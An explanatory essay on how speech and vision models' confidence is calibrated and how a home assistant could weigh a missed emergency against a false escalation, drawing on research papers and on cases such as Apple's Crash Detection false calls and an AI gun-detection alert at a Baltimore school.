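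The confidence percentages that models state can be less accurate on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) grouped answers that agreed and averaged the confidence that text models stated for them. The averages were off by about 18 points on familiar kinds of question and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training cut these errors to about 10 and 18 points, respectively.

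### What calibration measures and how to correct it

When a speech recogniser is calibrated, about 80% of the words it transcribes with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers can check this by sorting many words into bins by confidence and calculating the share of correct words in each bin. A reliability diagram plots this accuracy against confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the recogniser is calibrated and below it if the recogniser is overconfident.

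Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of words in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 900 words out of 1,000 have an average confidence of 95% and 94% of them are right. The other 100 have an average confidence of 75%, but only 45% are right. The ECE is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 points, although the confidence is 30 points too high for the second group. If "pills" and "overdose" tend to fall in that group, a low ECE doesn't mean the confidence scores for those words are reliable. Jia and Van hamme therefore emphasise the error in the worst bin.

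When a recogniser trained on audiobooks was tested on other audiobooks, its word confidence had an expected calibration error of 1.67% and a worst-bin error of 17.91%. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, these errors rose to 23.84% and 47.21%. Common Voice was a harsh test, because the recogniser's word error rate there was 46%, but a half-heard sentence from another room may be no easier to recognise.

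The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before applying softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

A T above 1 lowers the confidence of the leading token without changing which token leads. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 88% and 12% for two tokens become 73% and 27%. Developers find T by fitting it to recordings kept out of training, as *Semantic-Aware Confidence Calibration for Automated Audio Captioning* (2025) did with a version of Whisper that describes sounds. But a single T moves every score in the same direction, so it can't correct both errors when a recogniser is too confident about some tokens and not confident enough about others.

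In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) applied the correction selectively. They added noise to recordings and ran them through a mid-sized Whisper model. When the noise was at least three times as powerful as the speech, 11% of all tokens were wrong despite a confidence of 0.7 or more. In much milder noise, 5% were. They trained a small classifier to find tokens likely to be overconfident, then raised the temperature for those tokens only. In the heavy noise, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 58%, and the share of confident errors fell from 11.1% to 6.6%.

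However, the scores hardly improved at separating right tokens from wrong ones. At the cut-off where both kinds of mistake are equally common, the error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good separation. If 1% of sentences were emergencies, a detector that gave every sentence a 1% chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which sentences were emergencies. Huo and colleagues also excluded obvious hallucinations from their analysis, so the results don't show whether the method would catch a threat that Whisper had invented.

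Calibration works better with data from the setting where people will use the system. With the same recogniser, Jia and Van hamme's confidence estimator had a word-level expected calibration error of 18.62% on Common Voice when they trained it on audiobooks, and 2.27% when they trained it on 20,000 Common Voice recordings. A developer could collect that many recordings of ordinary household speech, but is very unlikely to get that many of real overdoses.

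### From "pills" to an overdose

Bayes' rule combines a recogniser's evidence with what was likely beforehand. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that before the recogniser writes the last word of "I took all the …", there is a 60% chance that the speaker is talking about bills, a 39% chance that it is the routine evening pills, and a 1% chance of an overdose. These starting probabilities are called priors. Suppose also that the recogniser writes "pills" with probability 0.9 if the speaker said "pills" and 0.1 if the speaker said "bills". If it writes "pills", the probability of an overdose is

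(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.42 ≈ 2.1%

Suppose the speaker is crying, and the probability of crying is 0.6 in an overdose and 0.03 otherwise. Crying is then 20 times as likely in an overdose, so it multiplies the odds of an overdose by 20.

| What happened | Prior | After "pills" | After "pills" and crying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the bills | 60% | 14.3% | 10.2% |
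| Took the routine pills | 39% | 83.6% | 59.4% |
| Took an overdose | 1% | 2.1% | 30.5% |

The word "pills" provides almost all the evidence against "bills", but it doesn't help distinguish an overdose from the evening dose. The odds of an overdose against an evening dose stay at 1 to 39 whatever the recogniser writes, and it is the crying that distinguishes them. In this example, a calibrated recogniser would on average be 86% confident when it wrote "pills", and it would be right 86% of the time. If a developer used that figure as the probability of an overdose, it would be 40 times too high. Calibrating the recogniser can't fix this, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether the person took an overdose or their evening dose.

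The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of one in 10,000, the same word and crying would give only about a 0.4% probability of an overdose. An assistant that knows someone reports their evening dose every night has good reason to lower the prior, though that habit doesn't rule out an overdose on any particular night.

If the recogniser had written "bills" instead, the chance of an overdose would be 0.17%. Crying would raise it to 3.3%, which is higher than for a calm speaker whose transcript said "pills". But if the recogniser passes on only its top transcript and the next stage treats "bills" as certain, the estimated probability of an overdose is zero, and crying can't raise it.

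A top transcript of "pills" doesn't show how clear the sound was. If the sound fitted both words equally well, the word would be no evidence either way, and crying would raise the overdose probability to about 17%. If the sound fitted "pills" 99 times better than the other word, the probability would be about 34%. A plain transcript is identical in both cases, but passing on the alternatives and their scores would preserve the difference. However, a recogniser's scores already reflect how likely it rates each word beforehand, so multiplying them by the priors counts some of the same information twice.

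Multiplying the odds by 20 assumes that the crying and the transcript are independent once the situation is known, which is doubtful because crying makes speech harder to recognise. If, when a speaker is crying, "pills" were transcribed correctly only 60% of the time and "bills" were transcribed as "pills" 40% of the time, the 30% estimate would fall to 20%. Counting the same evidence twice is a bigger danger. If the speaker is still crying in the next sentence and the assistant multiplies by 20 again, the estimate rises from 30% to 90%, although the assistant has learned almost nothing new.

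The calculation also assumes that the assistant detects crying perfectly. In the realtime voice study, Qwen Flash labeled the calm clip distressed in 15 of 20 runs. Suppose a detector had the same 75% false positive rate but never missed real crying. It would report distress in 90% of overdoses (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) and in about 76% of other cases (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.75), so a report of distress would raise the probability of an overdose only from 2.1% to about 2.5%.

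### Small transcription errors and large consequences

In a clinical test, a very small rise in word error rate came with a large rise in dangerous mistakes. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Whisper to transcribe 272 recorded consultations between clinicians and actors playing patients. They had a language model turn each transcript into a structured note with warning signs and a triage level. Then they added background noise to the recordings and repeated both steps with the same settings.

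Mild, steady background noise, such as office or traffic noise, raised the word error rate only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of unsafe outputs doubled, from 13.60% to 27.21%. GPT-5.2 compared each output with a reference that physicians had checked, and an output counted as unsafe if the model found at least one error that could plausibly increase the patient's risk.

Their examples show how a few errors can matter a lot. One patient had been in intense pain "for the last two hours", which the recogniser transcribed as two days. Another patient said they didn't see a rash, but the recogniser dropped the "don't". Each error changes only one word and leaves a sentence that looks normal.

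In the same mild noise, the triage level matched the one from the clean recording in 93% of cases, yet 44% of the notes gained at least one false critical warning. A developer who checked only whether the triage level was stable would have missed most of these errors. Background speech was much worse than steady noise at the same relative loudness, raising the share of unsafe outputs to 67%. This suggests that a television playing in the room could cause serious problems.

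A poor transcript can still get the important words right. Jin, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services*, tested 12 speech recognisers for TeleEMS, a system designed to help ambulance crews before they reach a patient. Four volunteers read 40 scripted emergency conversations into three microphones, making 480 recordings. Some recognisers had a much lower error rate for the symptoms than for the whole conversation, while others transcribed the symptoms badly but the rest well.

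Jin and colleagues also trained a language model to correct garbled symptoms, such as changing "shown up of breath" back to "shortness of breath". With transcripts from one Whisper model, the trained model recovered the exact symptoms 89% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. The trained model had an advantage because its training examples included garbled phrases from the same recordings.

The model also had an advantage because every conversation it processed was an emergency. On an ambulance call, "arts" may well be "ARDS", a dangerous lung condition, and the model made that correction, but a speaker at home probably means "arts". A repair model tuned to emergency calls would overestimate the likelihood of medical terms in home conversations and might wrongly change "bills" to "pills".

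Both studies used scripted or acted speech, but they suggest that an assistant needs to estimate its confidence in the few words that would change its response, including "not", the number of tablets and how long ago the person took them.

### Low confidence as a reason for a person to listen

*TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) proposes using a speech recogniser's low confidence to help decide which emergency callers get attention first. The system is designed for Caribbean dispatch centres during hurricanes and other disasters, when callers may have to wait. It transcribes each waiting caller's short description of the problem, extracts urgent details, measures distress in the voice, and then reorders the queue. A human dispatcher still decides how serious each case is.

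The confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

confidence = exp((1/N) Σ log p(token))

When confidence in the transcript is below 0.7, the dispatcher listens to the audio instead of relying on the transcript. When it is below 0.4, the system flags the call for immediate human review. Callers who sound distressed and have a low-confidence transcript go to the top of the queue, whatever the transcript contains. Calls with a high-confidence transcript and urgent words also get priority even if the voice is calm, because a trained responder may report a disaster calmly.

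Galbraith and colleagues argue that people under stress find it harder to maintain Standard English and shift towards the creole they speak most naturally. Speech recognisers do badly on creole. They cite earlier research in which a large Whisper model had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, while a smaller model trained on Patois had a rate of 30%. If they are right, recognisers will fail most often on the callers in the worst trouble, so a failed transcription is a clue that the caller may be in an emergency.

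Stress is less clearly linked to recognition errors than accent is. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports error rates 1.5 to 2 times as high for people speaking English as a second language. But it also found joyful speech harder to recognise than agitated negative speech. Similarly, *ASR and Emotional Speech* (2023) found recognition best for angry speech and worst for happy speech. Neither finding rules out that stressed speakers shift into creole, but emotion alone may not lower recognition confidence in the way TRIDENT relies on.

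Low confidence is also weaker evidence of danger for people whom the recogniser usually misunderstands. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has low confidence in 5% of one person's ordinary sentences and 30% of their sentences in an emergency. Low confidence then multiplies the odds of an emergency by six. For someone with a strong accent, the figures might be 60% and 80%, and the odds would rise by only a third. An assistant that used the same confidence cut-off for everybody would keep interrupting the second person on weak evidence.

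High confidence can also mislead. Suppose each word in "I took all the pills" is one token, and the first four have a probability of 0.99 each while "pills" has 0.5. TRIDENT's score is 0.86, well above the cut-off, although the word that matters could easily be wrong. The confident errors that Huo and colleagues reported in noise also had token scores of 0.7 or more, so a bad transcript may not trigger a review.

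The design can also miss emergencies when the caller is quiet. It sends a call with low confidence, no urgent words and little vocal distress to the routine queue, marked as a possible technical fault. A call from someone drowsy after an overdose might fit that description.

Galbraith and colleagues have not validated the system on real emergency calls and say they have not rigorously optimised the cut-offs. Having a person listen to the audio is better supported than the exact scores, because a recording can still be useful when its transcript is wrong. A home assistant usually has no dispatcher to listen, so it would need another way to respond when a transcript may be wrong.

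### When a model is sure about an ambiguous picture

Running a vision-language model several times on the same image can make an uncertain answer look certain. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls a pictured bag a pouch. The model keeps answering "pouch" when asked again, so the entropy of its answers is low. This happens because the randomness affects only the model's choice of words, after it has already settled on one interpretation of the image.

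Their method disturbs the picture instead. It adds slight random noise to make ten versions of the image and asks the same question about each one. It groups answers with the same meaning, picks one typical answer from each group, and calculates

uncertainty = Σ w_j w_k d(j, k)

for every pair of different groups j and k, where w is a group's share of the answers and d is the difference in meaning between the two typical answers. With the noise, the model in the example also answered "bag" and "pocket", which exposed the doubt. Ta and colleagues leave the question's wording alone because rewording it changed the answers more than the noise did, and would have measured the model's sensitivity to words.

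On a set of deliberately misleading images, the method scored an AUROC of 0.650 with Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.535 for the next-best method. The model's stated confidence scored 0.521 and its average token entropy scored 0.507, both barely better than guessing. The gain was much smaller with Gemma 3, where the method scored 0.665 and ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.660.

None of these tests involved emergencies, and a home camera would raise further problems. If a model labels every older person on a floor as collapsed, a little noise may not change its answer. The formula also weighs disagreement by meaning, not by consequences. It might treat "asleep" and "unconscious" as fairly similar answers, although a sleeping person needs quiet and an unconscious person needs an ambulance. Even a sharp picture may not show which is true, in which case the assistant needs new evidence, such as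 whether the person has moved a minute later.

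## Weighing a missed emergency against a false escalation

A 30% chance of an overdose may justify asking a question but not calling an ambulance. The probability that justifies acting can be found with a short calculation from how much harm each response does when it is wrong.

### Carrying on or calling

Suppose an assistant can do only two things, carry on or call the emergency services, and p is the probability of an emergency. C_false is the extra harm of calling when nothing is wrong, compared with carrying on. C_miss is the extra harm of carrying on during an emergency, compared with calling. The expected extra harm is (1 − p) × C_false for calling and p × C_miss for carrying on, so calling is better when

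p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The formula compares each mistake with the right action, not with a world in which nothing bad happened. An ambulance can't undo an overdose, so C_miss counts only the harm that calling would have prevented. If an overdose results in 1,000 units of harm when the assistant ignores it and 10 when the assistant calls for help, C_miss is 1,000 − 10, or 990. If a needless call causes 100 units of harm, the threshold is 100 / (100 + 990), or 9.2%.

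If the ambulance could only reduce the harm from 1,000 to 900, C_miss would be 100 and the threshold would be 50%. Even a severe emergency justifies a low threshold only to the extent that calling would help.

### Adding a question

Doctors face a version of this choice when deciding whether to treat a patient, but they can also run a test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

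For an assistant, a question does the work of the test. The costs below are in illustrative units.

| Response | Cost if no emergency | Cost if emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask | 1 | 100 |
| Call emergency services | 100 | 10 |

Weighting each cost by its probability gives the expected cost of each response:

- Carry on: 1,000p
- Ask: 1 × (1 − p) + 100p = 1 + 99p
- Call: 100 × (1 − p) + 10p = 100 − 90p

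Asking beats carrying on when p is above 1/901, or about 0.11%. Calling beats asking when p is above 99/189, or about 52%.

In the earlier example, the probability of an overdose was 2.1% when the transcript said "pills" and 30% if the speaker was also crying. At 2.1%, asking has an expected loss of about 3 units, against 21 for carrying on and 98 for calling. At 30%, asking has an expected loss of 31, against 300 for carrying on and 73 for calling. The assistant should ask in both cases.

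The lower threshold is only 0.11% because a needless question does so little harm here. At exactly 0.11%, the assistant would question 900 people who were fine for each one in danger, and the harm from those 900 questions would equal the harm that one useful question prevents.

Being able to ask a question also raises the probability of an emergency at which the assistant should call, from 9.2% to 52%. So if the assistant can't ask, perhaps because its speaker is broken, it should use the lower threshold.

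The losses assigned to asking depend on assumptions about the answers. Suppose the question itself adds 1 unit of loss and the assistant calls for help whenever the answer is alarming. To bring the loss in an emergency down to 100, the question has to uncover about 91% of emergencies, because 1 + 0.91 × 10 + 0.09 × 1,000 is about 100. It must also never lead to a needless call, and many real questions will not do this well.

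The threshold model, though, gives too little weight to asking in one respect. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that the model leads to too little testing when it reduces a graded test result to yes or no. Answers to questions are also graded, since a slurred "I'm fine" is much less reassuring than an irritated one. An assistant that can use this difference gets more from asking than the model accounts for.

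### Which conclusions survive different costs

Nobody knows the true costs, so it is worth changing them to see what happens to the thresholds.

| Change to the costs | Ask above | Call above | Best response at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 52% | Ask |
| A needless question costs 10, not 1 | 1.1% | 50% | Ask |
| A needless call costs 500, not 100 | 0.11% | 85% | Ask |
| A needless call costs 20, not 100 | 0.11% | 17% | Call |
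| Asking in an emergency costs 300, not 100 | 0.14% | 25% | Call |
| All three emergency costs are ten times higher | 0.01% | 10% | Call |

At 2.1%, asking is the best response in every row. Carrying on would be better only if a needless question did more than 19 units of harm, about a fifth as much as a needless call to the emergency services. Calling would be better only if a needless call did less than 3 units of harm.

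The conclusion is much weaker at 30%. The assistant should call straight away if a needless call does less than about 40 units of harm, or if asking first in an emergency does more than about 240. Asking could easily do that much harm if the person is too drowsy to answer or if each minute matters.

Raising the penalty for carrying on from 1,000 to 10,000, with the other penalties unchanged, leaves the threshold for calling at 52%, because that threshold depends only on the penalties for calling and asking. Someone who argues that the assistant should call sooner because overdoses are dangerous therefore has to show that asking loses valuable time.

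### A phone that calls after a crash

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022, according to Advisory Board's *Are Apple devices overwhelming emergency dispatchers?* (2023). The feature uses motion sensors, GPS, air pressure and sound to detect a severe car crash, then sounds an alarm. Originally, if the owner did not respond within 20 seconds, the device automatically called the emergency services with a recorded message.

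Skiers' sudden stops can also trigger automated crash alerts. Over one weekend in December 2022, the 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 such alerts from the county's four ski areas. The Colorado Sun reported that none of them involved an emergency. Seventy-one false alarms in a row are compatible with a true emergency rate of up to about 4%, which is below even the 9.2% threshold for an assistant that can't ask.

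Each of those calls went out only after the countdown had ended. Many skiers had no idea that their phones were calling, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. The device treated a lack of response as a sign of injury, but on a ski slope it mostly meant that the skier hadn't noticed the phone under thick clothing.

A home assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a fifth of the people who are fine don't hear its question, and it calls an ambulance for each of them. The expected loss from a needless question is then 1 + 0.2 × 100, or 21 units, and the threshold for asking rises from 0.11% to 2.3%. If the chance of an emergency is 2.1%, the assistant would do better to carry on than to ask. The problem is that it treats silence as an emergency, and repeating the question or asking it more loudly might solve this.

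Automated alerts put a considerable load on dispatch centres. Summit County, Colorado, received hundreds, and The Denver Gazette reported that device owners often didn't answer when dispatchers called back, so a deputy would ask the ski patrol to check the location. Pitkin County, also in Colorado, got 15 to 20 alerts a day with one or two operators on duty, who could put existing emergency calls on hold to take them. In Cook County, Minnesota, the single dispatcher handling the calls was also responsible for the local jail's inmates. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* gives a local estimate of nearly 30 hours lost. The Livermore Fire District says that crews have often had to find the device's owner in person, and found them unharmed.

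Other officials were less troubled. The sheriff of Grand County, Colorado, told The Colorado Sun that the calls were time-consuming but had not affected dispatch operations. In Vail, two iPhones alerted the dispatch centre at the same moment after a real car crash.

Apple adjusted Crash Detection several times. The iOS 16.3.1 update included changes that iMore's *iPhone 14's hapless Crash Detection feature tweaked in new iOS update* linked to the false calls, and iOS 16.4 added more in March 2023, according to MacRumors' *iOS 16.4 Further Optimizes iPhone 14's Crash Detection After False 911 Calls* (2023). A fall in false calls that spring would have been poor evidence that the updates worked, because the ski season was ending.

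Apple now describes a 10-second alert followed by 30 seconds of loud whoops, vibration and flashing lights. The second stage used to last 10 seconds, so an unconscious driver now waits 40 seconds for the call instead of 20, and everyone else has twice as long to cancel. Apple accepted a slightly greater risk from delay in real emergencies to reduce the number of needless calls. That seems reasonable for a car crash, because an ambulance will usually take many minutes to arrive anyway.

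### Guns that were not there, and one that was

A needless call can do far more damage when it brings armed police. On 20 October 2025, four Black teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of crisps. An Omnilert system that searches security-camera footage for guns flagged him as possibly armed.

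The Baltimore Banner published the school district's timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sent the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: District safety staff and a police representative reviewed it and cancelled it.
- 7:17: The school's principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23: Police arrived.

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes what followed, based on the lawsuit that the four filed in November 2026. Eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then forced them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer later thanked them for not running, which "would have been a real problem". That remark matters because the expected harm of a needless police call is an average over many outcomes, and a small chance that officers shoot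 someone can account for most of it. If one needless call in 20 ended as badly as a missed emergency, it would add 50 units to that average.

The people responsible for checking the alert had assessed it correctly within two minutes. The principal had enlarged the image on a phone, and Maryland's education inspector general found that doing so could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the notification. Each extra recipient might act on an alert that someone else has already dismissed. *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four, recommends that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers.

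Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Baltimore Banner that it had had no false positives. He also described contacting the parents of flagged pupils who turned out to have toy weapons, so he evidently did not count those alerts as false positives.

The lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. The threshold for calling is a 52% probability of an emergency, which is a different measure. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports figures from the inspector general that suggest the probability of an emergency was much lower than 90%. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they passed on to the district over two years required police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one flag in 2,500 needed a police response.

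As Matthews points out, this doesn't mean the software was wrong 99% of the time, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. High-scoring alerts may also be right more often than the rest. Still, a threshold for calling the police should be based on the probability that police are needed, which the software's scores didn't measure.

On 22 January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood incident, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, then killed himself. The school used the same company's system. The next day the school district said that the system had not detected the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

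The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert told WPLN News that the school had put the software on about a quarter of its cameras, and that the one in the cafeteria was pointing at a different part of the room. The same camera later detected police officers' guns, so the software was working. Under both explanations, the software never had a usable image of the gunman's weapon, and a lower threshold would have made no difference. A wounded student is suing the company, and the case is undecided. Lowering the threshold in response to Nashville would bring a district more incidents like the one at Kenwood, without better protection against a shooting outside the camera's view.

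The benefit of these systems is also uncertain. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* quotes Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who argues that shooters usually hide a gun until just before they fire, which leaves almost no time to intervene. Omnilert's chief executive replies that an alert still gives police the attacker's exact location. This dispute is about C_miss. A school shooting is about as bad as an emergency can be, but if Marlow is right, an alert seldom changes the outcome, so there is little benefit to weigh against the harm done to students like Allen.

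### Costs that arrive later

People respond less to alarms after hearing many false ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. Dispatchers in Grand County often screened out the automated calls from skiers' phones and did not ring back unless they had another sign of trouble. This was reasonable because so few of the calls were real, but an injured skier's phone would have played the same recorded message, so dispatchers could have missed a real emergency.

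Others switch the alarm off. Android Authority reported that some ski resorts put up signs asking visitors to update their devices or disable the feature. A skier who disabled it also lost it for the drive home. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) described a school that turned off an experimental detector after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns.

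Part of the harm from a false escalation therefore comes from emergencies missed later. Suppose a home assistant has a 5% chance of catching a real emergency during its life, and catching it would prevent 990 units of harm. Unplugging the device then causes an expected loss of about 50 units. If half of households unplug it after a needless ambulance call, alarm fatigue accounts for 25 of the 100 units in the table.

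An escalation also reveals private information. Crash Detection sends the phone's coordinates to the emergency services regardless of the owner's location settings, and it plays its message aloud. Few people would object to this after a car crash. But a home assistant that calls about an overdose may have to reveal what someone said in their own bedroom, and the relative or police officer who hears it will still know it even if the assistant turns out to have misheard.

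A false escalation may also make the person stop confiding. Someone who makes a bleak joke and then finds police at the door has a reason to say nothing the next time, when the danger may be real. Crisis lines face the same problem when they intervene against a caller's wishes. This harm is hard to measure because dispatch records include the needless call but not the person's later silence, and a developer who relied on those records would set C_false too low.

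### Can anyone add these harms together?

One objection is that a death, a humiliation and an hour of a dispatcher's time have no common unit. The difficulty is real, but refusing to assign numbers doesn't avoid the comparison. An assistant that calls at any probability above t behaves as if

C_miss / C_false = (1 − t) / t

A threshold of 10% implies that a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false escalation, and a threshold of 1% implies 99 times. Writing the ratio down lets other people dispute it. The ratio doesn't need to be exact, since the case for asking at 2.1% held across a wide range of assumed harms. The objection is stronger at 30%, where reasonable people could weigh the harms differently and reach opposite answers.

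It is also persuasive when a harm violates a right. Many people would say that an adult who understands the danger may refuse an ambulance, and that no number of units overrides this right. A developer can respect that by ruling out an ambulance call in such cases and choosing the least harmful remaining response, without assigning the right a value in units.

### When one person pays and another benefits

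In the overdose example, either mistake would harm the same person, but in the other cases a missed emergency and a false escalation harm different people. A needless call from a skier's phone could delay help for someone across the county, and a system meant to protect a whole school harmed Allen and his friends. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) observes that clinical uses of decision analysis had mainly concerned how an individual should choose, and treats decisions for a group as a separate category that includes welfare economics and moral philosophy. A clinical formula that weighs one patient's own risks and benefits would, if applied to a school, weigh harm to some people against benefit to others.

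A common reply is that the threshold improves every student's prospects. If each student has the same small chance of a false alarm and the same small chance of being saved, all of them could agree to the threshold before knowing how it will affect them.

That reply holds only if the risks are evenly spread, and they may not be. A speech recogniser that often misunderstands a particular accent will expose its speakers to more false escalations without protecting them any better. At Kenwood, Allen's grandfather asked whether race had played a part. The inspector general concluded that the software showed no bias, since it detects moving objects and doesn't use race. But such software could still raise more false alarms about Black students than white ones, and only a comparison of the error rates would settle that. The grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have reported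 a group of white boys, concerns the principal's decision rather than the software.

A developer can partly answer this objection by counting false escalations separately for each group and setting a higher C_false wherever a police visit is more dangerous, though neither step compensates someone the police have already handcuffed.

### One threshold, a billion users

A threshold for calling the emergency services that suits one household could overwhelm those services if a billion people used the same assistant. One needless call a year for every thousand users would add up to a million calls a year, or about 2,700 a day.

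More users bring proportionally more real emergencies as well as more false alarms, so the number of users alone doesn't change the right threshold for escalating. But the harm done by each additional needless call can grow. The first one of the evening takes a few minutes of a dispatcher's time, while the twentieth, at a centre with one dispatcher on duty, may leave someone with a stroke on hold.

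Copies of the same software also make the same mistakes at the same time. A convincing scream in a popular television drama could set off assistants in thousands of homes within a second, and one dispatch centre might receive hundreds of the resulting calls. Summit County had a milder version of this problem on a busy weekend, when its four ski areas were full of identical phones.

The formula can account for this if C_false includes the crowding caused by the assistant's own calls. If crowding raised the harm from a needless call from 100 units to 500, the call threshold would rise from 52% to 85%. The higher threshold would then reduce calls and crowding, so a developer has to adjust the threshold and the crowding estimate together until they are consistent. Someone testing the assistant in a single home would not see this crowding and would choose a threshold that is too low for widespread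 use.

Asking a user whether they need help doesn't add to a dispatch centre's workload as a false emergency call does. Even an assistant with a billion users can therefore ask on weak evidence, provided it doesn't call an ambulance every time someone fails to answer.

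## Asking before acting

A question is useful only if at least one answer would change what the assistant does next. By that test, some natural questions, such as "Did you say pills or bills?", are almost useless in a possible emergency.

### What a question is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of a question its value of information. For an assistant trying to limit harm,

value = L(now) − Σ P(answer) × L(after that answer)

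where L is the expected harm of the best response that involves no further questions. Asking first is worthwhile when

value > c + p × d

Here c is the harm of bothering the person, p is the probability of an emergency, and d is the extra harm the delay causes in a real emergency.

Suppose the assistant asks "Have you taken more than you should?" The figures in the first two columns are invented, and the last two columns show how each answer changes the earlier estimates of 2.1% for a calm speaker and 30% for a crying one.

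| Answer | If overdose | If not | 2.1% becomes | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 70% | 1% | 61% | 97% |
| "No" | 10% | 95% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Silence | 20% | 4% | 10% | 69% |

If the speaker is crying and the assistant cannot ask a question, the best response under the earlier table of losses is to call, with an expected loss of about 73 units. Asking first, then calling after a "yes" or silence and carrying on after a "no", reduces the expected loss by about 36 units, to about 37. If the annoyance of being asked adds 1 unit of loss, the assistant should ask first unless the delay would do more than about 115 units of harm in a real emergency. Of the 37 units, 30 come from people who have taken an overdose and deny it.

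Asking "Did you say pills or bills?" is much less useful. If the speaker is calm, confirming "pills" raises the chance of an overdose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, and confirming "bills" lowers it to zero. Carrying on is better than calling an ambulance either way, so the question is worth zero. Yet it would remove about 0.59 bits of uncertainty about what was said, four times as much as finding out whether there was an overdose. An assistant that chose questions by how much uncertainty they removed would ask the wrong one. If the speaker is crying, the question is worth about 10 units, because the answer "bills" would prevent an unnecessary ambulance call.

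*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might mean and gives each meaning a probability. It writes a few questions with fixed answers, then estimates how likely each answer is and how it would change those probabilities. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question's value exceeds the penalty. In four kinds of task, from guessing animals to diagnosing illness, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the method considers only one question ahead and relies on the model's own stated probabilities, which are often inaccurate.

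People also ask more when they are unsure or when a mistake would do more harm, but the stakes seem to affect them less than they should. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction. In some scenarios a mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and in others it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two possible actions instead of one, but by only about 4 when the stakes were higher. A model that copied these habits might check risky guesses hardly more often than harmless ones.

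### Acting while asking

Someone on the floor who isn't breathing could die while the assistant waits for an answer. The assistant should therefore call for help and ask "Can you hear me?" at the same time, then cancel the call if the person sits up and objects.

Acting first can also make sense in less urgent cases, if the user can easily correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REVOIR, which counts what the assistant would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting now. It asks only when asking has the higher value. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR often estimated that asking first had no benefit. In a test of household tasks where it could not count on corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences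 with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask, which satisfied 44%.

A mistaken emergency call is harder to correct than a mistaken answer. At Kenwood High School, police came because the principal didn't know that reviewers had cancelled the gun alert. Acting while still asking is therefore safest when a cancellation reliably reaches everyone who received the alert. An unconscious person can't correct an assistant that wrongly carries on as normal, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that the assistant chose well.

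Developers can't rely on a model's general reasoning to decide whether to ask before acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

### Early systems that asked again

Researchers applied decision theory to misheard speech long before language models. *DeepListener* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000) described a system that offered users help with their calendars and listened for a spoken reply. It kept a running probability for each thing the user might have meant and chose the response with the highest expected benefit. In one session it heard a muffled "yes". Acceptance was already the most likely meaning, but the system asked the user to repeat the answer because acting on a mistake would have been worse than asking. When it then heard "sure", it combined the evidence from every attempt and acted.

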